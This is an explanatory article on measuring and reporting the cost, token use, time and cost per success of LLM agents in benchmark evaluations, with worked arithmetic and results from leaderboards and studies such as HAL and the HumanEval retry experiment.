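# Reporting cost and efficiency in evaluations of LLM agents

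## Why an agent's accuracy needs its cost beside it

An LLM agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, to complete a task over many steps. The prompts, tools and control code around the model are called the scaffold. A run is one execution of an agent on a task. Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually a few characters long, and the companies that sell access to models bill by the token.

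Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a way to check each result. The main result they report is usually accuracy, the share of tasks an agent solves. But two agents with nearly the same accuracy can differ many times over in the tokens, money and time they use. That difference matters to anyone choosing an agent for daily use. Researchers who only want to judge a new design also need to know it, because extra spending can raise accuracy without any improvement in the design.

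*A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) lists cost-efficiency among the critical gaps in the field, along with safety and robustness. The survey's 2025 preprint had already raised the problem in a passage on future directions, crediting *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). According to the preprint, evaluations often put accuracy first and overlook cost, which can lead developers to build highly capable agents that use too many resources to be practical. The preprint recommended treating "cost efficiency as a core metric", recording token usage, fees for model calls, inference time (how long the model takes to produce its output) and overall resource consumption, and standardizing how these are measured.

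Some leaderboards, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, have since begun to show cost beside accuracy, but agreement on how to measure cost has been slower to develop. *MyAG* (July 2026), which describes a framework for building agent systems, reports that there is still no single widely adopted protocol for measuring efficiency. It cites the same two works for this claim, so it adds little independent evidence.

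### Where the bill comes from

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next. At every turn the scaffold therefore sends it the history of the run so far, including the instructions, the model's own earlier replies and whatever the tools returned. Suppose that an agent adds 2,000 tokens to this history in each turn and works for 20 turns. At the end the history is 40,000 tokens long. But the first call contained 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 40,000, and the provider bills for all of them:

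2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2,000 × 210 = 420,000 input tokens.

If an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its history each turn and resends the whole history every time, it sends 420,000 input tokens over 20 turns. At $2 per million input tokens, that costs $0.84, while sending the 40,000 tokens once would cost $0.08. These figures exclude output tokens, which providers bill separately and at a higher rate. For *n* turns of *d* tokens each, the total input is *d* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, so the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. An agent that takes 40 turns instead of 20 costs $3.28, almost four times as much.

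Prompt caching reduces the cost of resending the same text. The provider stores the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and, when a later prompt begins the same way, bills that part at a fraction of the normal input price. In the example, 380,000 of the 420,000 tokens repeat text from the previous call. At a tenth of the normal price, they cost $0.076. The 40,000 new tokens cost $0.08, so the bill falls from $0.84 to about $0.16.

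The saving from caching depends on how the scaffold builds its prompts. Caching works only on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so the documentation of Grafana, a monitoring software company, advises developers to keep the system prompt stable and put fixed content such as tool definitions first. A scaffold that wrote the current time at the top of every prompt would lose the discount. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that some providers, including Anthropic, also charge different rates for writing text into the cache and reading it back, and that the writing rate depends on how long the cache is to last.

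Comparisons of agents' efficiency can change depending on whether it is measured in tokens or dollars. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) is a case study of CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which agents try to reproduce the computational results of scientific papers. It plotted accuracy against tokens and then against dollars, and the pattern in the first plot did not hold in the second. The paper attributes this mainly to caching and providers' pricing. Some models run with the Codex CLI scaffold cached most aggressively, while the CORE-Agent scaffold did not cache at all. GPT-5.3-Codex was nevertheless the most efficient of the high-accuracy agents on both measures.

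### How much agents consume, and for what

The most detailed figures from real runs come from a study by Bai and colleagues that appeared in April 2026. They ran eight leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, in the same scaffold, OpenHands. Each model attempted every problem in SWE-bench Verified four times. The benchmark has 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub, each with the project's code and a set of tests. On average, a task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about code.

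Input tokens dominated the cost even with caching. The researchers attribute this to "exponential growth" of the input. If the history grows at a steady rate, the growth is quadratic rather than exponential, as in the example above, but the mechanism is the same. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they also broke down the cost by phase and type of token. Cache reads are by far the cheapest kind of token, but there were so many of them that they were the largest item in dollars in every phase of the work. In one run that the researchers followed round by round, the cost of cache reads rose gradually as the history grew, while the sudden jumps came from rounds that added new text by opening files, running tests, or writing a script or a closing summary. A long file that the agent opens early adds to the cost of every later round, at the discounted rate.

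A cost figure from one run of one task is weak evidence of what an agent usually costs, because the cost varies between runs of the same task. Runs on the same problem differed by up to 30 times in total tokens. Averaged over the 500 problems, the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the spread was wider on the more expensive problems.

Token use needs to be measured, because neither experts' time estimates nor agents' own forecasts predict it well. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each problem. Ranking the problems by these estimates agrees only weakly with ranking them by token use (Kendall's tau was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. Bai and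 colleagues also had the agents forecast their own token use after exploring the code. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, and the forecasts were systematically too low for all eight models.

The researchers ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost and compared success rates across the ranks. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, so the agents seem to have been repeating work without making progress. Nobody assigned the runs to be cheap or expensive, and a run that takes a wrong turn early will tend to go on longer. The result therefore does not establish that a tighter limit would have made the agents more accurate, but it does show that high consumption is a poor sign of thorough work.

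Across models, those that used more tokens were generally more accurate, but there were large exceptions: GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 reached strong accuracy with relatively few tokens, and Kimi K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 problems that all of them solved as on the 100 that none of them did, so extra work on harder problems doesn't explain the ranking. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved, while the increase for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 was under half a million. Accuracy scores don't show this difference, because they count every failure as zero regardless of its cost.

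### The HumanEval experiment

Longer runs may therefore add little accuracy, but fresh attempts can add more. Kapoor and colleagues drew the field's attention to this with a 2024 experiment. The argument does not depend on the models they used, which are long out of date. They tested agents on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. An agent sees a description of the function to write and a few example tests, and the benchmark then grades its code on further tests.

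They re-ran three published agents whose developers had released the code and reported high scores. All three try out the code that the model has written and respond when it fails the example tests. LDB debugs the failing program, and can use one model to write code and another to debug it. LATS explores alternative paths through the process of writing the code. Reflexion has the model write down why its answer was wrong before it tries again. Against these the researchers set GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their own, with a single call per problem, and three deliberately simple baselines:

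- *Retry* calls the same model again, up to five times in all, until the code passes the example tests. The temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the output, stays at zero, where models still vary a little from call to call.
- *Warming* does the same but raises the temperature as it goes, from 0 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two, so that the attempts differ more.
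- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves to a dearer one after each failure, by way of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B to GPT-4.

Each agent ran the whole benchmark five times. The accuracies below are means, with the lowest and highest of the five runs in brackets. The costs are mean totals for all 164 problems at April 2024 prices.

| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
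| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3 (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2 (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| LDB (Reflexion writes, GPT-4 debugs) | 92.9 (91.5–95.1) | $7.26 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0 (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0 (89.0–92.1) | $2.19 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6 (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| LDB (Reflexion writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 88.9 (86.6–91.5) | $4.19 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0 (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |
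| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8 (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0 (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 80.4 (78.7–83.5) | $9.49 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2 (78.7–82.9) | $0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9 (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 |

The most accurate of the elaborate agents, a version of LDB with GPT-4 as the debugger, beat warming by a tenth of a percentage point, which is less than one problem out of 164, at 2.6 times the cost. Kapoor and colleagues put that version together themselves; the original LDB paper never used GPT-4 as the debugger. LATS with GPT-4 cost 55 times as much as warming and scored about five points lower. Its average, like Reflexion's, was no better than that of GPT-4 alone, although the ranges overlap too much to call either agent worse. LDB with GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging offered a better tradeoff than the rest, costing a little less than warming and scoring about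 two points lower. Nearly all the money in the GPT-4 agents went on calls to GPT-4, so a change in its price would barely affect the ratios between their costs.

The newer GPT models may have seen HumanEval's problems in training, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions, which had less opportunity to do so. The results changed little. Warming reached 90.6% accuracy for $3.88 and LDB with GPT-4 reached 91.2% for $9.31, while the cost of LATS with GPT-4 rose to $360.02 for 83.5%. Escalation did better than before, reaching 87.6% for $0.42, compared with 86.5% for $2.94 from GPT-4 alone.

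Retrying works because a model that solves a problem only some of the time is more likely to solve it at least once in several attempts. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An agent that can use tests to identify the successful attempt therefore raises its accuracy on that problem from 30% to 83%, even though the model is no more capable and the scaffold does nothing but retry. Real attempts are less independent than this, especially at temperature zero, and warming is meant to make them more independent. The added cost is modest because the agent stops at the first attempt that passes, so easy problems cost no more than before. For GPT-4, warming raised cost by 27% and accuracy by 3.6 points, or about six problems.

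On harder problems, retrying with a larger budget can raise accuracy substantially. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, whose accuracy rose from near zero on the first try to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. When no test can identify the right answer, developers can still take a majority vote over many answers, which improves accuracy on several benchmarks.

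A ranking by accuracy alone therefore encourages developers to spend more, because it doesn't penalize an entrant for raising the number of attempts from five to five hundred. Leaving out cost also makes gains hard to explain. A team that adds a planning or reflection step usually adds model calls too, and without a baseline of similar cost, readers can't tell whether the step or the extra calls produced the gain. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper proposing a complex agent that had compared it with the retry, warming or escalation baselines on HumanEval. They argued that evaluations have to control for cost even when nobody cares about the money, and they considered it an open question whether debugging and reflection help with writing code at all.

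The researchers allowed that planning, reflection and debugging might still prove useful on harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, where a solution can involve changes across a large body of existing code. HumanEval is easy. GPT-4 alone solved all but about 17 of its problems, which left elaborate agents little room to do better, and the retry strategy could use the benchmark's example tests to decide when to try again. If the more complex techniques do help on harder tasks, agents that use them should beat simple retrying at the same cost, and checking this requires cost figures as well as accuracy.

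## Comparing agents by dollars and accuracy on a Pareto frontier

The simplest way to report cost and accuracy together is to plot one against the other, with a point for each agent. Kapoor and colleagues did this for their HumanEval results in 2024, measuring cost in dollars. Using dollars needs justification, because a model's price can change overnight while the model stays the same.

### Why buyers need dollar figures

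Kapoor and colleagues base their defence on a distinction between two uses of benchmarks. In one, model evaluation, researchers and model developers want to know which changes to training data or architecture make models more accurate. Dollar costs are unhelpful for this purpose because prices tend to fall, so results would go out of date, and because a large company may charge less than a small one due to economies of scale rather than a better model. Researchers therefore usually compare models by training compute or by the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts.

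In downstream evaluation, a developer wants to choose a model or an agent for a product. The developer will pay the market price whatever the reason for it, so the comparison should reflect falling prices and economies of scale. Proxies for cost can mislead. When the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B in 2024, it published a chart that used active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, in place of cost. On that chart, an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 it cost twice as much on Anyscale, a company that hosts models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that if every model developer picked the proxy that made its own model look good, such charts would stop being useful.

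A dollar figure can also mislead if the benchmark uses the system differently from how the buyer would. NovelQA tests language models on questions about novels and puts all the questions about one novel into a single prompt, so the model processes the book once. Real users would probably ask their questions one at a time, and the model would have to process the book again for each. Kapoor and colleagues compared putting the whole novel in the prompt with retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages and gives the model only those. The two were about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions came separately. Prompt caching would narrow that gap today, since every prompt could begin with the same novel.

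Because prices change, Kapoor and colleagues want evaluations to publish counts of input and output tokens beside the dollar figure, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. They built a simple web page that does this. A price change in September 2026 shows that evaluations now need to count cached tokens separately. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 with the same input, output and cache-writing prices as Fable 5, but cut the price of reading a million cached tokens from $1 to $0.25. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, put the model's cost at $3.76 per task in its index and estimated that the cut alone had saved about $1.40 per task. At a saving of $0.75 per million, that implies nearly 1.9 million cached tokens per task. A reader who had only the input and output totals couldn't have worked out the new cost.

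Dollars also provide a common unit for comparing agents with different scaffolds, which token counts don't always do. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, plots its frontier using steps per task and shows token use by the size of each point. It warns that scaffolds count steps and tokens differently, so comparisons between them give only a rough indication.

Measuring cost separately from accuracy lets developers optimize for both. Kapoor and colleagues did this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They started from DSPy, a framework that improves an agent's prompts automatically, partly by adding up to eight worked examples. The examples raise accuracy, but the user pays for them again in every prompt. The researchers changed the search to optimize for both high accuracy and short examples, and to vary the temperature, the number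 of examples and the formatting instructions. On 200 test questions, the resulting agent cost 53% less to run than the default DSPy versions with GPT-3.5 and 41% less with Llama-3-70B. Accuracy, measured by whether the agent found all the documents a question required, was similar. The researchers calculated that the savings would cover the cost of the search after 1,350 questions. Prompt caching would probably make the savings smaller now.

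### Dominance, the frontier and the convex hull

One agent dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and better on at least one of the two. The Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent dominates. Kapoor and colleagues used a looser test for inclusion in 2024, removing an agent only if another was significantly better on both measures.

Agent Arena, a leaderboard that the company Arena launched in June 2026, bases its frontier on real use. People bring their own work to the site, which assigns models to their sessions at random and collects signals such as whether users approve the result, complain about it or have to correct it. The frontier uses "net improvement" in place of accuracy. A model's net improvement is the average difference it makes to these signals, compared with an even mix of the models on the site. On 13 August, according to Arena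 (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored +11.95% at a median cost of $3.31 a task on its "Max" reasoning setting, and +12.19% at $1.78 on the lower "High" setting. The High setting therefore dominated the more expensive Max setting.

An agent can be undominated and still be a poor choice. In a later snapshot from Arena, three models made up the expensive end of the frontier: GPT-6.1 Sol (+13.72% at $0.75 a task), GPT-6 Astra (+15.15% at $4.12) and Claude Opus 5.5 (+20.35% at $6.17). The snapshot dates from after 19 October 2026, when, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), another of the models in it joined the leaderboard. Nothing dominates Astra, because Sol scores lower and Opus costs more. But suppose that a user sends each task to Opus with probability *p* and to Sol otherwise. The average cost is then

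0.75 + *p* × (6.17 − 0.75) dollars,

which equals Astra's $4.12 when *p* is about 0.62. The average score at that point is 13.72 + 0.62 × (20.35 − 13.72), or about +17.8%, which beats Astra by 2.7 points at the same cost. Sending only 22% of tasks to Opus would match Astra's score for about $1.92.

Adding every result that such mixtures can reach turns the frontier into a convex hull, whose upper edge connects agents with straight lines. Astra lies below that edge. Kapoor and colleagues drew their 2024 frontier this way, so it excludes GPT-4 on its own, even though no agent in the HumanEval experiment was both cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4. A program that sends hard tasks to the stronger model should do better than random assignment, and Arena (2026) reports that its own router matches the top models in Agent Arena at 37% lower cost.

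The calculation for Astra is approximate because it needs mean costs and Arena reports medians. An agent that costs $1 on nine tasks and $50 on the tenth has a median cost of $1 and a mean of $5.90. If Opus has more of these expensive tasks than Astra, the mixture would cost more than Astra on average. Arena also counts at most the first three tasks in a session, since later ones carry a longer history and cost more with any model. This makes the comparison between models fairer but leaves out some of the cost of long sessions.

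*The Open Agent Leaderboard* avoids the problem with medians by publishing average costs. It tests combinations of five agents and five models on six benchmarks, including ones for coding, customer service and research, without tuning the agents for any of them. The table shows the top five results from its launch announcement. The last column gives the success rate a user would get at the same cost per task by randomly dividing tasks between the first agent and the fourth.

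| Agent and model | Success rate | Cost per task | Mixture at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | – |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | 72% |
| Smolagent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | 67% |
| ReAct + Shortlisting, Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | – |
| ReAct + Shortlisting, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | 66% |

None of the other four agents dominates Claude Code or Smolagent, but the mixture beats both. It beats Claude Code by five points and Smolagent by a margin small enough to come from rounding.

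The hull matters even to a buyer who would never assign work at random. If a solved task is worth *v* dollars to the buyer, the best agent is the one with the highest *v* × success rate − cost. OpenAI Solo's success rate is 11 percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, and it costs $7.88 more, or about $72 for each additional task solved. Among these five agents, OpenAI Solo is therefore the best choice if a solved task is worth more than $72, and Gemini 3 Pro is the best choice if it is worth between about $1.06 and $72. Below that range, the buyer does better to use no agent. Claude Code and Smolagent are not the best choice at any value of *v*.

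That last option is also a point on the chart, at zero accuracy and zero cost, and including it can remove cheap agents from the hull. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, puts MiniMax M3 on its frontier with a pass rate of 6.5% at roughly $6 a task. Grok 4.5 passes 28.3% at roughly $11. Giving Grok a random 55% of the tasks and skipping the rest would also cost about $6 a task, averaged over all tasks, and would pass about 15%. This calculation assumes that skipping a task does no more harm than failing it, which is usually reasonable. It also treats all failures alike, though an agent that gives up does less damage than one that books a flight with the wrong credit card.

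### HAL's results across nine benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The leaderboard, known as HAL, used 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 in total. A shared program ran the agents and logged their token use. The researchers calculated costs at the prices of 24 September 2025, when a million input tokens cost $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $15 with Claude Opus 4.1.

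The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. In the other eight, a cheaper model was at least as accurate. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared there most often, in seven benchmarks, followed by GPT-5 and the low-effort version of o4-mini with four each. A cheap enough model can be on the frontier despite low accuracy, so Gemini 2.0 Flash isn't necessarily the best choice in those seven. Buyers may also have to weigh a small gain in accuracy against a much higher cost. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

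Paying for more reasoning often brought nothing. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lower.

The scaffold also affected cost. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 for the whole benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and was about two percentage points less accurate. We can't tell from this pair whether the model or the scaffold caused the ninefold gap, because both differ. Claude models generally did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's with SeeAct, so a buyer needs results for the particular combination. The researchers also compared a general-purpose scaffold with ones built for a particular benchmark. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, but also less accurate in 20. In September 2026, Arena tested 21 combinations of models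 and coding scaffolds and likewise found that the scaffold could change cost significantly even where success rates were similar.

HAL draws each frontier twice, once in dollars and once in tokens, and the two often differ. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it attempted, but on the dollar frontier in only one. It used fairly few tokens, but its input tokens cost 12 times as much as GPT-5's. The token chart shows which models would become good value if their prices fell. Such falls do happen, and Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 had become 80% cheaper since its release. Other researchers have since re-analysed HAL's data to test how reliable its frontiers are.

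Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models so it can work on measuring reliability. The site's highlighted results all come from models released in 2025, so it is no longer a guide to what to buy, but some of its comparisons are still instructive. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, o3 with tools scored 9.2% for $111.11, and o4-mini with a single prompt got the same score for $1.74. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, where it scored 51.1% for $412.42. It has since lost that place to the newer Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 77.8% for $87.16 running in Claude Code. After correcting some grading errors by hand, the team raised that score to 95.5% and declared the benchmark solved.

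### The practice in late 2026

Many benchmarks and leaderboards now report cost beside accuracy, for different reasons. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which covers a series of puzzle benchmarks, plots score against cost per task because the organisation regards efficiency as part of intelligence. It joins the points for one model at different reasoning levels, so that readers can see where extra reasoning stops helping, and leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. This use of dollars is open to Kapoor and colleagues' objection, because the leaderboard is meant to measure models' intelligence, which a price cut doesn't change. ARC-AGI-3, the newest benchmark in the series, partly meets the objection by also counting agents' actions, which doesn't depend on providers' prices. Agents explore unfamiliar interactive environments, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains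 that the benchmark compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark of customer-service and sales software from Salesforce, tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in which the agent has to change business records correctly while talking to a simulated customer. The top eight systems scored within three percentage points of each other. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 83.6% and cost $16.12 for the whole benchmark, or about three cents a task. Claude Opus 5 came second and cost $191.00, nearly 12 times as much. Their order was fairly stable over three rounds, with Gemini first each time and averaging 85.5%, against 83.3% for Opus.

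The size of the gap is less certain for any particular buyer, because Banerjee and colleagues calculated every system's cost from list prices and ignored caching. This treats the systems alike but may not match anyone's bill. They reported no cost for three systems that ran on the researchers' own hardware and had no price per token. One of them scored 79.6%, close behind the leaders, but a dollar frontier can't include it until someone estimates the hardware cost.

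Missing prices affect Agent Arena too. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November leaves ten of its 69 models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, off the cost chart because too few of their sessions had a measured cost. The 15 models on the frontier run from GPT-6 Luna at $0.01 a task to Claude Fable 5.2 at $33.11, nearly four times the cost of the next most accurate, Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra has dropped off the frontier because Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher on coding tasks at about a sixth of the cost. Frontiers like this go out of date within months. None of the nine models on Agent Arena's overall frontier in mid-August was still on it in the autumn snapshot.

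The frontier also depends on what counts as success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), 18 models each attempted 507 business tasks 20 times. When success was measured by single attempts, the frontier consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. When a task counted only if the model completed it in all 20 attempts, GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol. The second frontier is more useful to a company that will run the same workflow thousands of times without supervision.

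## Other measures: tokens, time, cost per success and fixed budgets

Frontiers that measure cost in dollars are useful to buyers, but they go out of date when prices change. They also don't show how long the work took or how an agent would have performed with a larger budget.

### Tokens and steps

Counts of tokens or steps (the turns or tool calls in a run) are better than dollars for model evaluation because they stay the same when a provider changes its prices, and evaluators can collect them for models that have no price per token. Using HAL's token counts, for example, Kapoor and colleagues found that models that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of nine benchmarks. Higher accuracy on these benchmarks had mostly not come with better token efficiency.

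Token counts are most informative when the model stays the same and only the scaffold changes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AgentDiet, which prunes an agent's history as it works. AgentDiet cut input tokens by up to 59.7% without lowering success. The saving in dollars may be smaller, because editing the history can lose cache discounts.

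Dong and colleagues argue that token counts are not comparable between models. Model families split text into tokens differently, so the same file can be longer for one model than for another. A token also takes much more computation in a large model than in a small one. A total that includes both cached input and output tokens mixes items with very different prices.

Models can rank differently by token use than by dollar cost. *Efficient Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested several models in one scaffold on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research and reasoning. OpenAI's o1 answered 52% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 53%. GPT-4.1 used 243,000 tokens per question, about 3.5 times as many as o1's 69,000, but o1 cost at least 2.7 times as much in dollars.

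Steps are even harder to compare, since one step may be a single mouse click or a script that does the work of fifty clicks.

### Time

Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a run to its end, including the model's own work, the tools it calls and any delay at the provider. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* plots a combined score against the average time, cost and tokens per task in separate charts, using three attempts at each of 322 tasks from three benchmarks. The cost chart includes a Pareto line. Artificial Analysis counts only the time when the agent is running, not the time needed to start the test environment or grade the result. Its cost figures are what a customer who pays by the token would owe after cache discounts. Many people use coding agents through a subscription instead, so their costs will differ.

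Wall-clock time is hard to measure fairly because it depends on the evaluator's access to the model as well as on the agent. Kapoor and colleagues left it out of HAL for this reason. They ran agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and providers limit how much a customer can send in a given period. An agent that hits the limit has to wait or retry, so its time would not represent ordinary use.

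FutureSearch's *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?* reports times as well as costs on Deep Research Bench, a web research benchmark. It draws one frontier for accuracy and cost and another for accuracy and time. Claude Opus 4.6 on its low reasoning setting scored 53.1%, taking about 130 seconds and costing $0.24 per task. The high setting raised the score to 55% but took about six minutes and cost $0.55 per task. FutureSearch warns that the times partly reflect its own rate limits, which vary by provider, so comparing times between two settings of one model is safer than comparing them between models from different companies.

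Average times also hide slow runs. If an agent finishes 95 of 100 tasks in two minutes each and the other five in 40 minutes each, its median time is two minutes and its mean is 3.9 minutes, but one user in twenty waits 40 minutes. Tail latency describes this slow end of the distribution, for example as the 99th percentile, the time that only the slowest 1% of runs exceed. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent design, lists predictable latency under many simultaneous requests as one of the things businesses need. Measuring the tail takes many runs, though. One of the coding benchmarks above uses three attempts at each of 66 tasks, which puts only about two runs beyond the 99th percentile.

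Dong and colleagues recommend plotting success against deadlines and stating the hardware and compute limits. The curve shows the share of tasks the agent had completed correctly by each deadline. A failed run counts as unfinished at every deadline, so an agent can't look fast by giving up early.

An average taken over successful runs has no such protection, as results from Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, show. Their benchmark has 100 tasks in which an agent watches a simulated website until something happens, such as a share reaching a certain price, and then responds. They gave GPT-5.4 one of two tools for waiting. The *sleep* tool pauses for a time that the agent chooses. The *wait_for* tool compares the page with an earlier copy every second and calls the model only when something new appears. These are the results for tasks that lasted up to 40 minutes:

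| | *sleep* | *wait_for* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 38.9 s | 54.8 s |

Agents with the *sleep* tool had shorter reaction times, but these were measured only on successful tasks, and most of the failures with *sleep* came from runs in which the agent gave up before the event. These agents cost ten times as much because they checked so often. They tended to pause for only five or ten seconds, or not at all, and every check meant another call to the model with a longer history. A leaderboard with only success and speed would not have shown this difference in cost.

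Some controls disappear before a slow agent can use them, such as a link with a countdown or the prompt a computer briefly shows at startup. Dong and colleagues propose a measure for these that doesn't need a clock. If the benchmark gives the agent *N* chances to look at the screen and act while the control is available, and the agent acts correctly on chance *k*, it scores (*N* − *k* + 1)/*N*. Acting on the second of five chances scores 0.8, and missing the control scores zero. Faster hardware doesn't change the score, so the measure is suitable for comparing models. But real countdowns run in seconds, so Dong and colleagues want evaluators to report missed deadlines as well.

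### Cost per success

Cost per success combines cost and accuracy in one number. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a single problem as

*v* = *C*/*R*,

where *C* is the expected cost of one attempt and *R* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The formula gives the expected spending of someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. That person pays *C* for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − *R*, is back at the start, so *v* = *C* + (1 − *R*)*v*, which simplifies to *C*/*R*.

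Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks at $1 an attempt and another solves 80% at $3. The first costs $2.50 per success and the second $3.75. The first agent therefore ranks higher on cost per success, although it fails three times as often.

That ranking is right if the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success at no cost. Letting the cheap agent try up to four times, stopping at the first success, would solve 87% of tasks for an average of $2.18 per task, which beats the expensive agent on both cost and accuracy. But if the user can't tell a good result from a bad one, retrying doesn't help, because they don't know when to stop. With one attempt per task, the expensive agent is better if a solved task is worth more than $5.

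Checking a result often takes someone's time. If checking costs *k* dollars per attempt, the costs per success become (1 + *k*)/0.4 and (3 + *k*)/0.8, which are equal when *k* is $1. At $30 an hour, $1 pays for two minutes of a reviewer's time, so the more reliable agent is cheaper per success if each check takes longer than that. Dong and colleagues include verification in their version of the measure, along with tool calls and running the environment. They ask evaluators to report both dollars per attempt and dollars per verified success, with the prices used.

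Grading errors also affect cost per success. Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and concluded that the agent had succeeded in 10.7% of them. If the same were true of the agent above with a 40% success rate, its real success rate would be about 46% and its cost per success $2.15. The audit did not cover runs marked as successes, where mistakes would make an agent look cheaper than it is.

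The assumption of independence fails when an agent can't solve some tasks at all. For example, an agent might always solve one task and never solve another, with each attempt costing $1. Half of its attempts succeed, so its pooled cost per success is $2. A second agent that solves each task half the time also has a cost per success of $2. With retries, the second agent would solve both tasks for an average of $4, but the first agent would still solve only one, however much was spent.

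Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost for each problem separately before averaging. The cost is infinite for a problem that a model never solves, so they also estimate what a human expert would charge and use whichever is cheaper. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the average cost per problem with an expert available was $15.33 for Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 for o3-mini. This method assumes that the buyer knows in advance which problems to send to the expert. It also requires many attempts per problem, because a model that succeeds one time in 20 has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

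*Efficient Agents* calculates cost per success over groups of tasks, which brings back the pooling problem. A model's overall figure can badly mislead someone with hard questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model, solved 17.6% of the GAIA questions at about two cents a question, or $0.13 per success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 61.8% at $3.54 per success, 27 times as much. But the small model solved none of the questions in the hardest of GAIA's three levels, so its cost per success there was infinite, while Claude's was $9.04.

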